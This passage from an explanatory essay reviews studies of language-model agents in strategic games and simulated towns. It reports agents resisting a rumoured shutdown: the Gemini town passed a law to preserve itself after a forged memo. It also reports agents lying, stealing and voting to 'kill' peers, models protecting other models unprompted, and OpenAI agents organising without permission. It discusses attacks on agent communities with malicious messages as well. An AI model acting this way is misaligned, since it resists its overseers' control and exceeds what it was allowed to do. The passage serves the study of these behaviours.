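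Being overlooked may have helped Qwen3, as it does in the truel. Qwen3 won 9.4% of its games against people, more than any of the other three models from the first experiment, and people aimed only 3.9% of their eliminations at it. The 3.9% figure is hard to interpret because the models did not all play the same number of games.

The game counts are also inconsistent. The first account reports 162 games between AIs, and the later one reports 146. The difference may be the 16 games that Gemini played against itself. But the later account also gives a total of 698 games, 605 of them with people, which leaves only 93 between AIs. The broad patterns are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

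### Attacking first and paying for defence

An outsider that fears an alliance may attack before it has any evidence of hostile plans. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested how readily language models do this. Each player could attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. Payoffs were ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and versions of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games under each of four sets of rules.

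| Rules | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who can exchange messages | 42.5% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |

In the basic two-player game, the attack nearly always came in the first round, before the players had learned anything about each other. Messages made attacks less common, even though nobody had to keep a promise. An alliance might therefore avoid some early attacks just by talking to outsiders.

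Fighting was more common with three players than with two, but part of the increase may come simply from having one more player who might attack. If the players in the basic game had attacked independently and with the same probability, adding a third would have raised the rate of fighting from 65% to about 79%. The models differed a good deal in their aggression, so this effect is probably smaller than that. No two players could form an alliance against the third.

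*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem like paying for a common defence. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe may destroy all their savings. Each player keeps 20 if all six pay an equal share, or 40 if nobody pays and the catastrophe does not happen, so paying is better for the group only if the risk is above 50%.

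Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every risk above zero, and four still contributed when there was no risk. Some could work out which choice was better but hardly changed how much they contributed. When the instructions said that only a player's own payoff mattered, GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model to contribute little at low risk and its share at high risk.

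An alliance of such agents would probably fund its defence, but it might keep doing so long after the threat had gone. It could also fail because one member stopped contributing. In groups that mixed two models and were contributing just enough to reach the target, a single agent that stopped in the last round often caused the group to miss it. Groups that had contributed more than they needed to could still reach the target, much as an alliance with a spare member can survive losing one.

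These players all started with equal resources. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that cooperation among language models is fragile when some have more control over a shared resource. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), agents that could rob each other gradually agreed to obey others, until one agent ruled them all. Submission may be a more natural response to danger than an alliance of equals, at least when one agent is clearly stronger.

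### Towns under attack

The company Emergence AI put communities of language-model agents under attack. According to Inc. Russia, a business publication, the company built eight virtual towns with ten agents each. Seven towns each ran on a single model, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth used several. The agents worked, earned money and voted on laws. Most towns lasted 16 days, but all the agents in the Grok town ran out of energy and shut down on day four.

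Emergence sent the other seven towns malicious messages, some of which seemed to come from a fellow resident. Agents in every town recognised the danger and warned their neighbours. But some kept handling the harmful material, or saved it in their long-term memory as if it were useful. One tried to return to it about 46 hours after the attack ended.

The company then showed all the agents a forged memo claiming that people were planning a law to shut down their world. None of the towns' agents checked the claim before they began acting on it. Within 78 minutes, the Gemini town had passed a law to preserve its legacy. Some agents in the DeepSeek town published a correction in less than three hours, but the false story kept circulating. The Claude agents took two days to correct it. None of the towns coped with all the tests.

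Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, counts seven worlds, probably leaving out the mixed one. Barkley also reports that agents accepted false information from others and voted to "kill" one of their own. An outsider that can persuade an alliance's members to eliminate each other might not have to defeat them itself. The experiment had only one town for each model, so it cannot show which model best resists an attack.

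AI systems have also acted together when nobody planned an alliance. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found that all eight models it tested acted to protect another model without being told to. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently organised themselves without permission, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

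### What a determined outsider would do differently

The thieves in the Junior High Game always reveal themselves in the first round and attack the weakest player, and the agents had evolved over 200 generations against this behaviour. A determined outsider could instead behave well until it was strong, as the human-like agents did by accident. It could also bribe some members to desert, which the thieves cannot do because they never give other players anything.

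An attacker that fails could try again. If an alliance has a 97% chance of defeating each attack, it is more likely than not to lose at least once in 23 attacks. Most of the games end after a few dozen rounds and then start over, so they provide little evidence about an opponent that learns from each failure.

The strongest case for alliances depends on tools that the agents in these experiments did not have. The agents could not prove what code they were running, sign an agreement that would enforce itself, or merge into a single agent. The promises broken in Diplomacy were not binding, and better tools might make such promises hold. The stakes were also low. Murphy warns that behaviour in *Agent Island* may not carry over to higher-stakes situations, and a model that treats betrayal as part of a game might act differently if its ally faced a real loss.

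These studies also used older models. Guo and colleagues used models from 2024, and even the newest have stronger successors. Greater ability could help an alliance plan ahead and detect lies, but it would also help an attacker, and the studies have conflicting results on whether more capable models work better together.

Failures in such games are therefore more informative than successes. If a group loses to a simple script, or acts on a forged memo without checking it, a cleverer opponent could exploit the same weakness. Beating the script shows only that the group can handle an enemy that cannot learn.
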